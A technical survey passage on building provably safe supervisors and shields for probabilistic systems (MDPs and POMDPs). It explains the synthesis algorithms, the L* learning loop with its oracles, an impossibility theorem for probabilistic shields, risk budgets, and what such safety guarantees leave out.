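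When a counterexample is real, the algorithm must choose which agent's supervisor to change. Wu and colleagues label each shared action as active for the one agent that initiates it and passive for the others. The algorithm traces the counterexample path backwards to the last active action and restricts the agent that initiated it.

The example has two agents and a limit of 0.3 on the probability of failure within N − 1 steps. The first counterexample uses action c, which the first agent initiates, so the algorithm forbids c there. The second takes action a twice and has a probability of 0.81, but it exists only in the simplified model, which the algorithm then refines. The third uses action b, which makes the second agent fail immediately with probability 0.5, so the algorithm forbids b as well. The second agent can then only move along a chain of states with a, and it needs at least N steps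 to fail, one more than the limit covers.

The compositional check does not compute the safest joint policy, so the algorithm cannot protect that policy when it removes paths. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a local supervisor may block its agent as a result. If no supervisors can meet the requirement, the algorithm keeps removing paths until at least one agent has no actions left. Wu and colleagues suggest that, at run time, agents could avoid actions that lead to a dead end. The bound would still hold, since forbidding more actions cannot raise the worst case, but this works only if another action remains.

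### Solving for all the choices at once

Other researchers hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, use a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. A variable y(s, a) is 1 if the supervisor allows a in s and 0 if it forbids it. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, give an encoding for upper bounds on a failure probability. When the transition probabilities are known exactly, it comes down to

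```
maximise    Σ y(s, a)
subject to  x(s0) ≤ p
            x(s) = 1                                     in every bad state
            x(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′) − (1 − y(s, a))   in every other state, for every a
            Σ y(s, a) ≥ 1, summed over a                 in every state
```

with every x(s) between 0 and 1. If y(s, a) is 0, the right-hand side of the third constraint cannot exceed 0, so a forbidden action has no influence on the risk. The last constraint rules out dead ends.

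A solver of this kind finds a supervisor that allows as many actions as possible or, in Dräger and colleagues' version, one with the smallest total penalty for the actions it forbids. It also produces usable supervisors before it finishes, so an engineer can stop it early. The problem is NP-hard, and run times vary widely. With one commercial solver, Dräger and colleagues needed less than four seconds for a model with 96,666 states but 209 seconds for one with 21,593. Computing a single policy for the smaller model took 2.2 seconds. Huynh and colleagues report results for models with hundreds of thousands of states.

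In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) state much the same conditions as logical constraints for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver returns an arbitrary supervisor that meets these constraints, so their prototype then adds allowed actions until it can add no more. They also noticed that counting allowed actions can overstate the system's freedom, because a solver can raise the count by allowing every action in states that the system can no longer reach.

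These encodings produce supervisors without memory. In the two-choice example, such a supervisor permits less than one with memory, which could forbid c only after a. A POMDP poses a more basic problem, because a supervisor cannot apply a rule such as "forbid a in state s" if it cannot determine whether the system is in s.

### When the state is hidden

Zhang and colleagues adapt the loop to POMDPs by having the automaton read pairs of an observation and an action. A finite horizon allows only finitely many histories, so an automaton can represent any set of deterministic policies. Deterministic policies are enough because meeting a single probability bound never requires randomising.

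The product now has to track the hidden state s, the latest observation z and the automaton's state q:

`T((s, z, q), a, (s′, z′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, z′)` if δ(q, (z, a)) = q′

This is an ordinary MDP, but standard model checking would give the wrong answer because it would let a policy use the hidden state. Suppose a person is equally likely to stand to the left or right of a robot, the robot cannot tell which, and moving towards the person causes a collision. A policy with access to the person's position could cause a collision with probability 1, but one that relies on observations can do so with probability at most 0.5. The check must find the maximum probability over observation-based policies only. Zhang and colleagues classify this problem as EXPTIME-complete for finite horizons, so exact algorithms need exponential time in the worst case.

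The supervisor also has to be compact. A complete list of allowed histories grows with every step, but many histories require the same restrictions, and an automaton can represent them with a single state. To find this automaton, Zhang et al. and Wu et al. both use L\*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

L\* reconstructs an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether the automaton should accept a given string. A *conjecture* tests a complete candidate, and if the candidate is wrong, the answer includes a string it classifies wrongly. L\* records the answers in a table. Each row stands for a string, each column for a possible continuation, and an entry is 1 if the automaton should accept the row's string followed by the column's. Rows with identical entries become a single state of the candidate. Before L\* proposes a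 candidate, it fills in more of the table until two conditions hold: extending a row's string by one symbol always gives a row that matches an existing one, and matching rows still match when their strings are extended by the same symbol.

In its original setting, L\* finds the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time. That result assumes a fixed target, which supervisor synthesis does not have. Many supervisors may meet the same requirement, and whether a history is acceptable depends on what else the supervisor allows. There may be no best supervisor, because *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that maximal permissiveness and probabilistic safety are incompatible.

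Zhang and colleagues deal with this by making yes answers provisional. For a membership query, their algorithm treats the string as a policy of its own and computes the probability that the system produces those observations and fails. If this probability alone exceeds the threshold, the answer is permanently no. Otherwise it is yes, but a later check can change it to no. Wu and colleagues' version for visible states is more permissive at first, accepting any path that exists in the model, whatever its probability.

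### The three checks

Before the loop begins, the POMDP algorithm computes the lowest and highest failure probabilities that any observation-based policy can produce. If the highest is within the threshold, it returns a supervisor that allows everything. If even the lowest is too high, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, L\* proposes candidate supervisors, and each must pass three checks, which Zhang and colleagues call oracles.

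- OracleP checks that the candidate allows everything the safest policy would do. If an action is missing, L\* has to put it back.
- OracleB looks for dead ends within the horizon. Some arise only because L\* has not yet queried the possible next actions, and more queries can settle those. If every next action has already received the answer no, the algorithm forbids the histories that lead to the dead end. This can create new dead ends one step earlier, so it works backwards until none remain.
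- OracleS checks the bound itself. If some observation-based policy still exceeds the threshold, it selects a history for the supervisor to forbid.

OracleS selects that history by taking the worst policy and grouping together all runs with the same observations and actions, since the supervisor cannot tell them apart. It adds up the failure probabilities in each group and picks the group with the largest total. If that choice conflicts with the safest policy, OracleS tries the next largest. It cannot run out of groups, because if all the worst policy's failures came from histories that the safest policy also produces, the worst policy could not fail more often than the safest one, so it would also meet the threshold.

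### Why the loop ends and what it proves

The termination argument relies on the finite horizon. With a finite alphabet Σ of observation–action pairs and a horizon of k steps, there are finitely many strings to classify, and an answer can change from yes to no but never back. The algorithm rejects a string either because it exceeds the threshold by itself or because it begins with a string already forbidden, and neither of these can change later. The argument would fail if OracleP required a rejected string, but it requires only strings of the safest policy. Those never exceed the threshold, OracleS skips them, and OracleB runs only after the candidate contains them all, so it finds no dead ends among them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds is at most twice the number of strings.

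The algorithm is sound, meaning that any supervisor it returns meets the requirement. This is because it returns a candidate only after OracleS has confirmed the bound for every observation-based policy that the candidate allows. A random guess that passed the same checks would be just as safe as a candidate found by L\*, so the guarantee is exactly as reliable as the check inside OracleS.

Completeness means that the algorithm returns a supervisor whenever one exists. If one exists, the safest policy meets the threshold, and OracleP ensures that every accepted candidate contains that policy. In the worst case, the supervisor allows only that policy. OracleS may have forbidden harmless histories, so the proof guarantees that the supervisor is correct but not that it is permissive.

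The bound on the number of rounds grows like |Σ|ᵏ. Two observations and three actions give six pairs, which form 258 strings of up to three steps. For a horizon of 50 steps, as in the collision formula, there are about 8 × 10³⁸ strings of full length. The computation grows only polynomially with the size of the POMDP, so the horizon limits the method. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, because forbidding a history also removes all its continuations, but the only run they work through in the 2017 paper has a horizon of three. The journal version, *Supervisor synthesis of POMDP via automata learning* (Wu, Zhang and Lin, 2021), adds a case study on human–robot collaboration.

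### A run with five states

The example has states s0 to s4, actions a1, a2 and a3, and two possible observations, z1 and z2. State s4 is the failure state, and the requirement is

`P≤0.28 [ F≤3 fail ]`

The probability of failure within three steps ranges from 0 to 0.96 depending on the policy, so the loop must exclude unsafe policies. The safest policy takes a1, then a3. Membership queries immediately reject a2 and a3 as first actions, leaving only a1.

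| Round | Check that fails | What it finds | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OracleP | the candidate forbids a3 after a1 | L\* extends its table to allow it |
| 2 | OracleB | after a1 twice, reading z1 leaves no action | a1 becomes forbidden as the second action |
| 3 | OracleS | worst case 0.919 | forbids (z1, a1)(z1, a2)(z2, a1) |
| 4 | OracleS | worst case 0.3882 | forbids (z1, a1)(z1, a2)(z1, a1) |
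| 5 | OracleS | worst case still too high | forbids (z1, a1)(z1, a2)(z1, a3) |
| 6 | none | worst case 0.271 | the algorithm returns the supervisor |

The error in round 1 comes from merging rows. The table did not yet distinguish the start from the situation after a1, so the candidate forbade a3 in both.

A similar merger explains the large improvement after round 3. OracleS removed a history with a failure probability of 0.2916, yet the worst-case failure probability fell by more than 0.5. Until then, L\* had treated "a1, then a2" the same as "a1, then a3", and every action is acceptable after "a1, then a3". The counterexample made L\* separate the two, and new membership queries then rejected related histories. The removed history would have failed a membership query too, since 0.2916 is above the threshold, but L\* had not yet needed to query it.

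Round 4, by contrast, removes a history with a failure probability of only 0.1179, well below 0.28, and no membership query would have rejected it. It must be removed because of the failure probability that the other allowed histories add to the total.

The finished supervisor requires a1 first and then allows a2 or a3. After a3, it allows any action. After a2, it allows only a2 for the last step if z1 was read both times. The safest policy alone would have had no risk within the horizon, so the extra choices add a possible risk of up to 0.271.

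### How reliable is the check?

Exact checking becomes too slow as the horizon grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with a modified version of POMCP, a planning method based on Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of histories by simulating the POMDP many times. At each history h it usually picks the allowed action a with the highest value of

`V(ha) + c · √( log N(h) / N(ha) )`

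where V(ha) is the average result so far of taking a after h, N counts visits, and c sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Each simulation runs to the full horizon and returns the probability that the system is then in a failure state. The average at the root of the tree serves as the estimate of the highest failure probability.

This estimate tends to be too low. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the direction of the error, but it follows from how the search works. Every simulation follows some observation-based policy, so its expected result cannot exceed the true maximum. The average also includes simulations that explore other actions, which usually give lower results. Suppose that in the two-choice example 70 out of 100 simulations choose (a, c) and each of the other three policies gets 10. The expected average is then 0.316, although the true maximum is 0.36.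 With a threshold of 0.35, an unsafe supervisor would pass.

More simulations reduce the error, but slowly. Zhang and colleagues give an error band of ±9·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) after n simulations, valid once n is large enough, where δ is presumably the chance of falling outside the band (the printed sentence has this reversed). For a million simulations and δ = 1%, the band is ±0.029. The supervisor in the five-state example clears its threshold by only 0.009, and narrowing the band to ±0.009 would take about 11 million simulations. The example avoids this problem because Zhang and colleagues designed it to be easy to check.

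If OracleS uses this search, the soundness proof no longer applies as it stands. The supervisor that the algorithm returns probably meets the bound, but the most likely error is a failure probability above it. The same risk is worse in the initial computation, where underestimating the highest failure probability may lead the algorithm to return the supervisor that allows everything. An error in the lowest failure probability tends not to affect safety, because the search overestimates it and may only cause the algorithm to give up when a supervisor exists.

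A reported violation is easier to confirm than a reported success, because the search also returns a policy whose exact failure probability can be computed and compared with the bound. Accepting a supervisor requires an upper limit on the failure probability of every policy. Ordinary model checking of the product gives one such limit by letting policies use the hidden state. This extra information can only raise the maximum, so a supervisor that passes the test is safe, even if whoever chooses among the allowed actions can see more than the supervisor can. The test may also reject safe supervisors. For the robot that does not know which side the person is on, it gives an upper limit of 1, although the true maximum is 0.5.

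Later methods narrow this gap. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that starts with the fully observable value as an upper bound and the value of a simple fixed policy as a lower bound. It then explores the belief states where the two differ most. The paper proves that the true maximum lies between the bounds at every stage, so the algorithm can stop at any time and still give valid bounds. On a benchmark with a robot moving through a grid with obstacles, it bounded the maximum between 0.782 and 0.783 in 33 seconds.

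An unsuitable planner can give badly misleading results on the same benchmark. Many POMDP planners multiply future results by a discount factor slightly below 1 at each step, so later events count for less. With a factor of 0.95, a standard planner put the maximum between 0.028 and 0.049. Zhang and colleagues avoid this particular error because their modified search uses a fixed horizon and no discount.

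Sound bounds are not always tight. On a large refuelling benchmark, Ho and colleagues obtained only the range 0.328 to 0.999 after more than 20 minutes. They prove that the lower bound converges if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but the upper bound, which matters most for a safety check, may never converge when the horizon is unbounded. A fixed horizon leaves only finitely many belief states to explore, and Ho and colleagues name this as a case where convergence can be guaranteed.

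Another option is to compute values only on a grid of belief states and bound the rounding error. For a related problem with T steps and S states, *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) keeps the total error to at most ε by rounding probabilities to multiples of about ε/((T + 1)·S). For five states, three steps and an error of 0.009, such a grid would have about a trillion points, far too many for a problem with 258 histories. But for a fixed number of states, the grid grows polynomially with the horizon, while the number of histories grows exponentially.

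A practical approach would be to keep the fast search for most of the loop and use a sound upper bound when deciding whether to accept a supervisor, including the initial decision to allow everything. Only these decisions depend on having considered every policy. When the search finds a violation, an exact calculation for the policy it found can confirm it. With the upper bound added, the original soundness proof would apply again. The supervisor might be more restrictive than necessary, or the algorithm might fail to accept one at all if the bound stayed too loose.

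In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by first computing a policy with another tool and then using L\* to learn a small automaton that reproduces it. The policy gives L\* a fixed target wherever it specifies an action, and heuristics fill the gaps. The automaton and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, so a model checker can compute the failure probability without searching over policies. But the result is a single policy, which leaves the system no choices.

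## How much freedom can a supervisor leave without losing the guarantee?

How much a supervisor can allow depends partly on what it can remember. In the two-choice example, a supervisor that remembers the first action can forbid c after a and allow it otherwise. The table compares this supervisor with three memoryless ones for a threshold of 0.24.

| Supervisor | First action | At s1 | Highest risk |
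|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | a or b | d | 0.24 |
| No memory | b | c or d | 0.24 |
| No memory, everything allowed | a or b | c or d | 0.36 |
| Remembers the first action | a or b | d after a, c or d after b | 0.24 |

Each of the first two supervisors excludes one safe policy that the supervisor with memory allows. Those two supervisors allow three actions each, so we can't tell which is better by counting allowed actions.

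A supervisor without memory can also gain some freedom by randomising, which Dräger and colleagues include in their definition. If it allows a in 44% of runs and, independently, c in 44% of runs, the highest risk is (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.44)², or about 0.238.

Memory stops being enough once the system itself randomises. If the system tosses a fair coin between a and b, its risk is

`0.2 + 0.06·y + 0.04·z`

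where y is the probability that it takes c after a, and z the probability that it takes c after b. The risk is exactly 0.24 with y = 2/3 and z = 0, and again with y = 0 and z = 1. With y = 2/3 and z = 1 it is 0.28. When a run arrives at s1 through a, nothing in its history reveals what the system would have done after b, so the supervisor can't tell whether c is still affordable.

### No shield can allow every safe policy

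*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Linus Heck and colleagues, states this difficulty as a theorem about shields. At each step, the agent (whatever steers the system) proposes a choice, which may be random, such as "a or b with equal probability". The shield either allows the choice or restricts the agent to the actions that keep the risk as low as still possible. The shield may use the whole history, including the probabilities the agent chose at earlier steps.

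An engineer would want two things from a shield:

- *Strong safety*: the shielded system meets the limit whatever policy the agent follows.
- *Strong permissiveness*: if the agent's policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield has both properties. In the model for a threshold of 0.5, the start state leads to s1 or s2 with probability 1/2 each. Each of these offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the remaining two states are the harmless outcome and the bad one.

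An agent that takes the fatal action only at s1 has a risk of 0.5, and so does an agent that takes it only at s2. A strongly permissive shield must not intervene with either. A third agent would take the fatal action in either state. If its run reaches s1, its history and choice are the same as the first agent's, so the shield must allow the action. If it reaches s2, they are the same as the second agent's, so the shield must allow it there too. The third agent therefore fails with certainty, and the shield never intervenes.

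The argument also works for other thresholds if the transition probabilities are changed. With a limit of 1%, the initial state could lead to s1 and s2 with probability 1% each and otherwise to the harmless state. A fatal choice in one of s1 and s2 then brings the total risk to exactly 1%, while fatal choices in both bring it to 2%, which exceeds the limit.

The conflict disappears at a threshold of 0. No branch may contain any risk, so what the agent would have done on other branches doesn't matter. The shield can allow every action after which the system can still avoid the bad state with certainty. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced these shields, now called classical shields, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and proved both properties, which they called "correctness" and "minimal interference". Their definition of correctness also requires at least one available action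 at every step, which rules out dead ends.

Current tools compute such shields by elimination. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides a continuous state space into a grid and starts with the cells that satisfy the safety requirement. It then removes any cell where every action might lead out of the remaining set, repeating until nothing changes. The most permissive shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the remaining cells. In the paper's example, a player decides every tenth of a second whether to hit a ball that must never stop bouncing, and a hit works only when the ball is at least four metres up. The tool finds each cell's possible successors by simulation, so it can miss a rare outcome.

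A classical shield can also run in a system with unavoidable risk if it allows only the lowest-risk actions. But it then blocks an action that raises the risk by one in a million, even if the risk limit is 20%.

### Why comparing actions one at a time gives no bound

Jansen and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Their δ-shield computes the lowest risk that is still achievable after each action and compares it with the lowest risk achievable from the current state. It allows the action if

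`δ · (lowest risk after the action) ≤ (lowest risk from the state)`

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action at most twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

In the two-choice example, action a raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.16 to 0.24, and action c raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, both by a factor of 1.5. If δ is at most 2/3, the shield allows every action and the risk can reach 0.36. If δ is higher, only b and d remain, and the risk is 0.16. No value of δ produces any of the supervisors whose highest risk is 0.24.

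The shield makes each comparison without a record of the increases it has already allowed, so they can compound. Two increases by a factor of 1.5 multiply the risk by 2.25, and ten multiply it by about 58 (unless the risk reaches 1 first).

A δ-shield can break the risk limit even in a single step. If the limit is 0.1 and the safest action has a risk of exactly 0.1, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.14. The shield can also be too strict. In a state with a completely safe action, it blocks every action that carries any risk, even in a model where no policy could break the limit. Heck and colleagues show that both failures are possible for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

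An additive version of the rule allows an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than a fixed amount. This avoids the problem with zero, but these increases can still add up over a run.

Looking further ahead does not remove the problem. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) check a PCTL formula at every step. Their shield simulates a learned model to estimate whether the agent's policy will stay safe for the next n steps with a high enough probability, and otherwise hands control to a backup policy. They acknowledge that this method lacks the strict guarantees of classical shields. Even an exact check would let risk build up over time, because it would also start afresh at each step. A policy that always has a 1% risk over the next 50 steps has a risk of nearly 10% over 500.

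Thresholds can still be useful as settings that a developer tunes by trial and error. In one environment of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a slippery floor beside lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps it. But an engineer who needs to limit the overall risk has to track it across the whole run.

### Keeping a tally

Heck and colleagues do this with a quantity called *incurred risk*. Each choice in a run may raise the lowest risk that is still achievable. The incurred risk adds up these increases, each weighted by the probability of getting that far:

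```
incurred risk = Σ Pr(run up to step k) ·
                (lowest risk after the choice at step k
                 − lowest risk before it)
```

Their *optimistic shield* allows a choice as long as this total is no more than the threshold minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. In the two-choice example, the allowance is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. Action a uses all of it. Taking c afterwards would add 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12, so the shield blocks c. Action b adds nothing, and c after b adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which equals the allowance, so the shield allows it. For an agent that does not randomise, the optimistic shield therefore acts exactly like the supervisor that remembers the first action.

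With the coin toss, the shield fails because its tally covers only the branch that the run follows and leaves out any risk the agent would have taken on the other. The toss uses 0.04 of the allowance. After a, the remaining allowance is enough to take c with probability 2/3, and after b it is enough to take c every time. An agent that uses both permissions has a risk of 0.28. In the five-state model, the optimistic shield lets the reckless agent fail every time.

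The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, so it never interferes with a safe policy. Its safety guarantee is weak, since it ensures only that the choices along the observed run could always have come from some safe policy.

The *pessimistic shield* starts from the highest risk that any policy could produce and subtracts the reduction in risk from each safer choice the agent makes. Until this figure falls to the threshold, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the two-choice example, the highest risk is 0.36 and must fall by 0.12. Action b lowers it by exactly that amount, so the agent may then choose freely between c and d. Action a doesn't lower it and a coin toss lowers it by only 0.06, so the shield replaces either of them with b. The result is the same as with the supervisor without memory that forbids a.

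This shield is strongly safe. It blocks a choice only if the run so far could belong to an unsafe policy, but that condition often holds. In the five-state model, the shield never allows a fatal action, although allowing one at s1 alone would be safe.

*Saturated shields* lie between the two. A shield is saturated if it is strongly safe but would no longer be if it allowed any further policy. The supervisor that remembers the first action is saturated at a threshold of 0.24, because the highest risk of every mixture of a and b is already exactly 0.24. The pessimistic shield is not saturated, because it could also allow a followed by d.

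A model can have many saturated shields. In the five-state model, one allows the fatal action with probability up to 0.5 in each of s1 and s2, another allows it freely at s1 and never at s2, and any other pair of limits that adds up to 1 also gives a saturated shield. None of these is more permissive than the others, so someone has to decide how to divide the allowed risk between the states. Pooling the permissions of all saturated shields gives exactly the optimistic shield, which is why each of its permissions looks harmless on its own.

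Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but for models with loops their proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding such a shield.

### Building a shield from experience

As a practical alternative, they approach a saturated shield gradually, using records of an agent's behavior. The *offline* construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of histories and the choices the agent made after them. For each entry, it computes the highest risk that any policy could produce if the shield also allowed that choice, and adds the permission if this risk is within the threshold.

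Every intermediate shield is safe, so the construction can stop at any time. Wu and colleagues' loop works in the opposite direction, and its supervisor is safe only after the final check.

The order of the log affects which actions the shield permits. If the first entry for the five-state model is the fatal action at s1, the shield accepts it and must then reject the fatal action at s2. A permission the agent hardly needs can therefore use up risk that would have been more useful elsewhere.

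The *online* construction needs no log. In the first episode, the agent may take only the safest actions. After each episode, the algorithm goes through the choices the agent proposed and adds those it can safely allow to the shield for the next episode. A risky choice is therefore always blocked the first time the agent proposes it.

Adding the permission immediately, instead of making the agent wait, breaks the guarantee. In the five-state model, suppose the run reaches s1 and the reckless agent proposes the fatal action. Allowing it there gives a maximum risk of 0.5, so the check succeeds and the agent takes the action. If the run had reached s2 instead, the same check would have succeeded there, because the shield would not yet have contained the permission for s1. Each updated shield is safe, but the agent fails with certainty because it can take the fatal action in whichever of the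 two states it reaches. Adding permissions between episodes avoids this problem because the algorithm fixes them before the random transition to s1 or s2.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models:

- a slippery corridor with a pit, with 15 states
- a power-management system that serves requests until its battery runs out, with 797 states
- two drone-delivery tasks, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states

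Three agents ran on each model: a greedy one that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that chooses at random. With three thresholds per model, this makes 36 combinations. The table shows the greedy agent's results on two of the models at a threshold of 0.2. Each cell contains the risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Proved safe? | Power management | Larger drone model |
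|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.479 | 0.912 |
| Classical | yes | 0, 77% | 0, 16% |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0, 77% | 0, 16% |
| Additive local | no | 0.479, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| Optimistic | no | 0.165, 100% | 0.586, 97% |
| Online | yes | 0.062, 87% | 0.197, 73% |
| Offline | yes | 0.097, 91% | 0.200, 74% |
| Offline, without memory | yes | 0.155, 92% | 0, 16% |

The additive local shield allowed the power-management agent practically every choice, and the risk stayed at more than twice the limit. On the larger drone model, the risk happened to stay within the limit, and the shield allowed more choices than any shield that comes with a proof. The risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, and a user could not have predicted which ones without checking each.

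The table's risk figures for the online, optimistic and pessimistic shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while a model checker computed the others for runs of any length. This probably explains why the optimistic shield shows a risk of only 0.165 for power management although it blocked almost nothing. The online shield's 0.062 is probably too low for the same reason. The offline shield's 0.097 is fairer to compare with 0.479, and the proof limits the risk to 0.2 for both shields in any case.

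Classical shields can be very restrictive even when no intervention is needed. The greedy agent in the corridor has a risk of 0.125 without a shield, so it already meets a limit of 0.2. The classical shield still allowed only 2% of its choices, while the online shield allowed 94%. With a limit of 0.05, none of the shields with a proof allowed more than 2%.

Giving the shield memory had mixed effects. On the larger drone model, the greedy agent got no benefit from a constructed shield without memory. On the power-management model, the shield without memory allowed slightly more than the one with it, and for the random agent the difference was large (100% without memory, 84% with it). A permission that ignores history applies every time the agent returns to a state, while one that depends on history applies only when the agent repeats that exact history, which a random agent seldom does.

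The shields are fast enough for many uses. On a single processor core, including simulator time, the classical shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 choices per second and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. Longer episodes slow the online shield, and its slowest rate with episodes of 200 steps was about 300 choices per second. The online shield also needed between 72 and 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield needed at most about 11. The smaller drone model needed the most memory, so the number of recorded histories seems to matter more than model size. In most cases the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

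### Declaring the risk in advance

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that have no information about the agent's plans for other branches. If the agent supplies that information, a shield can be safe and still allow the best safe policy. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) requires the agent to declare a risk budget for each possible next state along with its action. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from its state. These budgets resemble the quotas in the algorithm for continuing PCTL, except that they limit the probability of harm instead of setting a minimum probability of safety.

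In the five-state model, the agent that takes the fatal action only at s1 declares a budget of 1 for s1 and 0 for s2. The average is 0.5, which meets the limit. The agent that takes it only at s2 declares the reverse. The agent that takes it at both states would need a budget of 1 for each, which averages 1, so the shield rejects the declaration before the run reaches either state.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent attach different budgets to different actions. With a threshold of 0.24, the coin-tossing agent in the two-choice example could declare a budget for s1 of about 0.533 if it takes a and 0.4 if it takes b. These budgets let it take c with probability up to 2/3 after a, but never after b. They prove that every policy that respects the budgets is safe, and that for every safe policy there is one that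 respects the budgets and earns almost as much reward. No reward is lost if the shield's figures for the lowest achievable risk are exact.

The 2025 experiments include a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a limit of 1% on the probability of being caught. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It took longer to learn than without a shield, especially where the most direct route was too dangerous and it had to find a detour. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar shield that works without a known model by learning its risk estimates. Its limit holds only up to an error that shrinks as the estimates improve.

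Budgets only work if the agent can declare them. A learning program can treat them as additional actions, but a human operator or an existing planner usually supplies only the action. Someone else would then have to divide up the risk in advance, which again means choosing between saturated shields.

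## What does the guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

Whichever algorithm builds the supervisor, the proof establishes that every policy the supervisor allows satisfies the specified formula from the specified initial state, if the model is right and the system never takes a forbidden action. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note that correctness is "only defined relative to the desired properties", and that the guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system.

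A model can be wrong in many ways. For example, its probabilities may be inaccurate, or sensors may err more often than assumed. Even with a perfect model, the guarantee covers less than people might expect from the words "provably safe".

The condition about forbidden actions limits what can count as an action, because Wu and colleagues assume that the supervisor can disable any action. Software can refuse a command to move a robot arm, but it can't stop a person from walking into the welding cell. Events like that belong in the transition probabilities, which is how the welding-cell model handles the operator's 10% chance of entering.

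### Every policy

The strongest part of the guarantee is that it covers every policy the supervisor allows, even the worst, so it requires no knowledge of how the system makes its choices. The system could be a neural network in its first hour of training or a program designed to cause the failure. In the two-choice example with c forbidden, even a program designed to reach s2 succeeds with probability at most 0.24. The guarantee also covers an agent that revises its plans during a run, because the policies it covers include history-dependent ones.

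With hidden states, "every policy" means every policy based on the observations in the model. The robot that cannot tell which side a person is on can cause a collision with probability at most 0.5. If engineers later add a camera that shows where the person is, this maximum could rise to 1, and a bound calculated for the old observations would no longer apply.

### A hundred missions

If the supervisor guarantees `P≤0.01 [ F fail ]` for one mission, the risk still accumulates over repeated missions, as it did over the welding cell's production cycles. Over 100 independent missions with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one failure is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). If every mission starts from the same initial state, this is also the highest total risk the guarantee permits, because the 1% limit holds for each new mission even if the agent learns from earlier ones and behaves differently. To keep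 the total risk over 100 missions at 1%, each mission would need a limit of about 0.01%.

When a guarantee limits the risk at each step, the risk likewise accumulates over the steps of a single mission. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) derives a lower bound of (βγ)ᴴ on the probability of staying safe for H steps, where β is the probability that an action the shield admits is in fact admissible, and γ is the probability that an admissible action keeps the system safe for one step. With both at 0.99, the lower bound for 50 steps is only 37%, although the actual system may do much better.

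### Risk partway through a run

A bound from the initial state applies to the average over everything that might happen next. A delivery robot that takes a side street one time in ten, always crashes there, and never crashes anywhere else satisfies `P≤0.1 [ F fail ]`, even though it is certain to crash once it enters the side street.

A nested formula rules this out:

`P≥1 [ G ( ¬fail → P≤0.1 [ F fail ] ) ]`

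In every state the robot can reach before a failure, the remaining risk of failure must be at most 10%. The side street has a remaining risk of 100%, so the formula is false. The formula needs the condition ¬fail because the probability of failure is 100% once a failure has happened. Without that condition, the formula would forbid failure altogether.

The stricter formula may be impossible to satisfy. In the two-choice example, the policy (b, d) meets a limit of 0.21 when risk is measured from the initial state, but 40% of its runs reach s1, where the risk is at least 0.4 whatever the system does. Every policy reaches s1 with some probability, so none can keep the risk below 0.21 at every state it reaches. The engineer would have to change the system or accept that the risk in some runs will rise well above the limit. Nested formulas also make synthesis harder.

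The original bound still limits how often a run can become very risky. The remaining risk is a martingale, so it can rise and fall during a run, but its average over all runs stays at its initial value. If the initial risk is p, the chance that the remaining risk ever reaches q is at most p/q. With an initial risk of 10%, at most a fifth of runs ever face a risk of 50% or more. *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (2013) uses a martingale in a planner whose risk tolerance changes with the information available.

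### After the last step

A time-bounded formula places no limit on what happens after its horizon. In the two-choice example, no policy can reach s2 in one step, so `P≤0.21 [ F≤1 s2 ]` holds even if the supervisor allows everything. Within two steps, the probability of reaching s2 can be 0.36. Wu and colleagues' learning procedure accepts every path longer than the horizon, because such paths don't affect whether the requirement is met.

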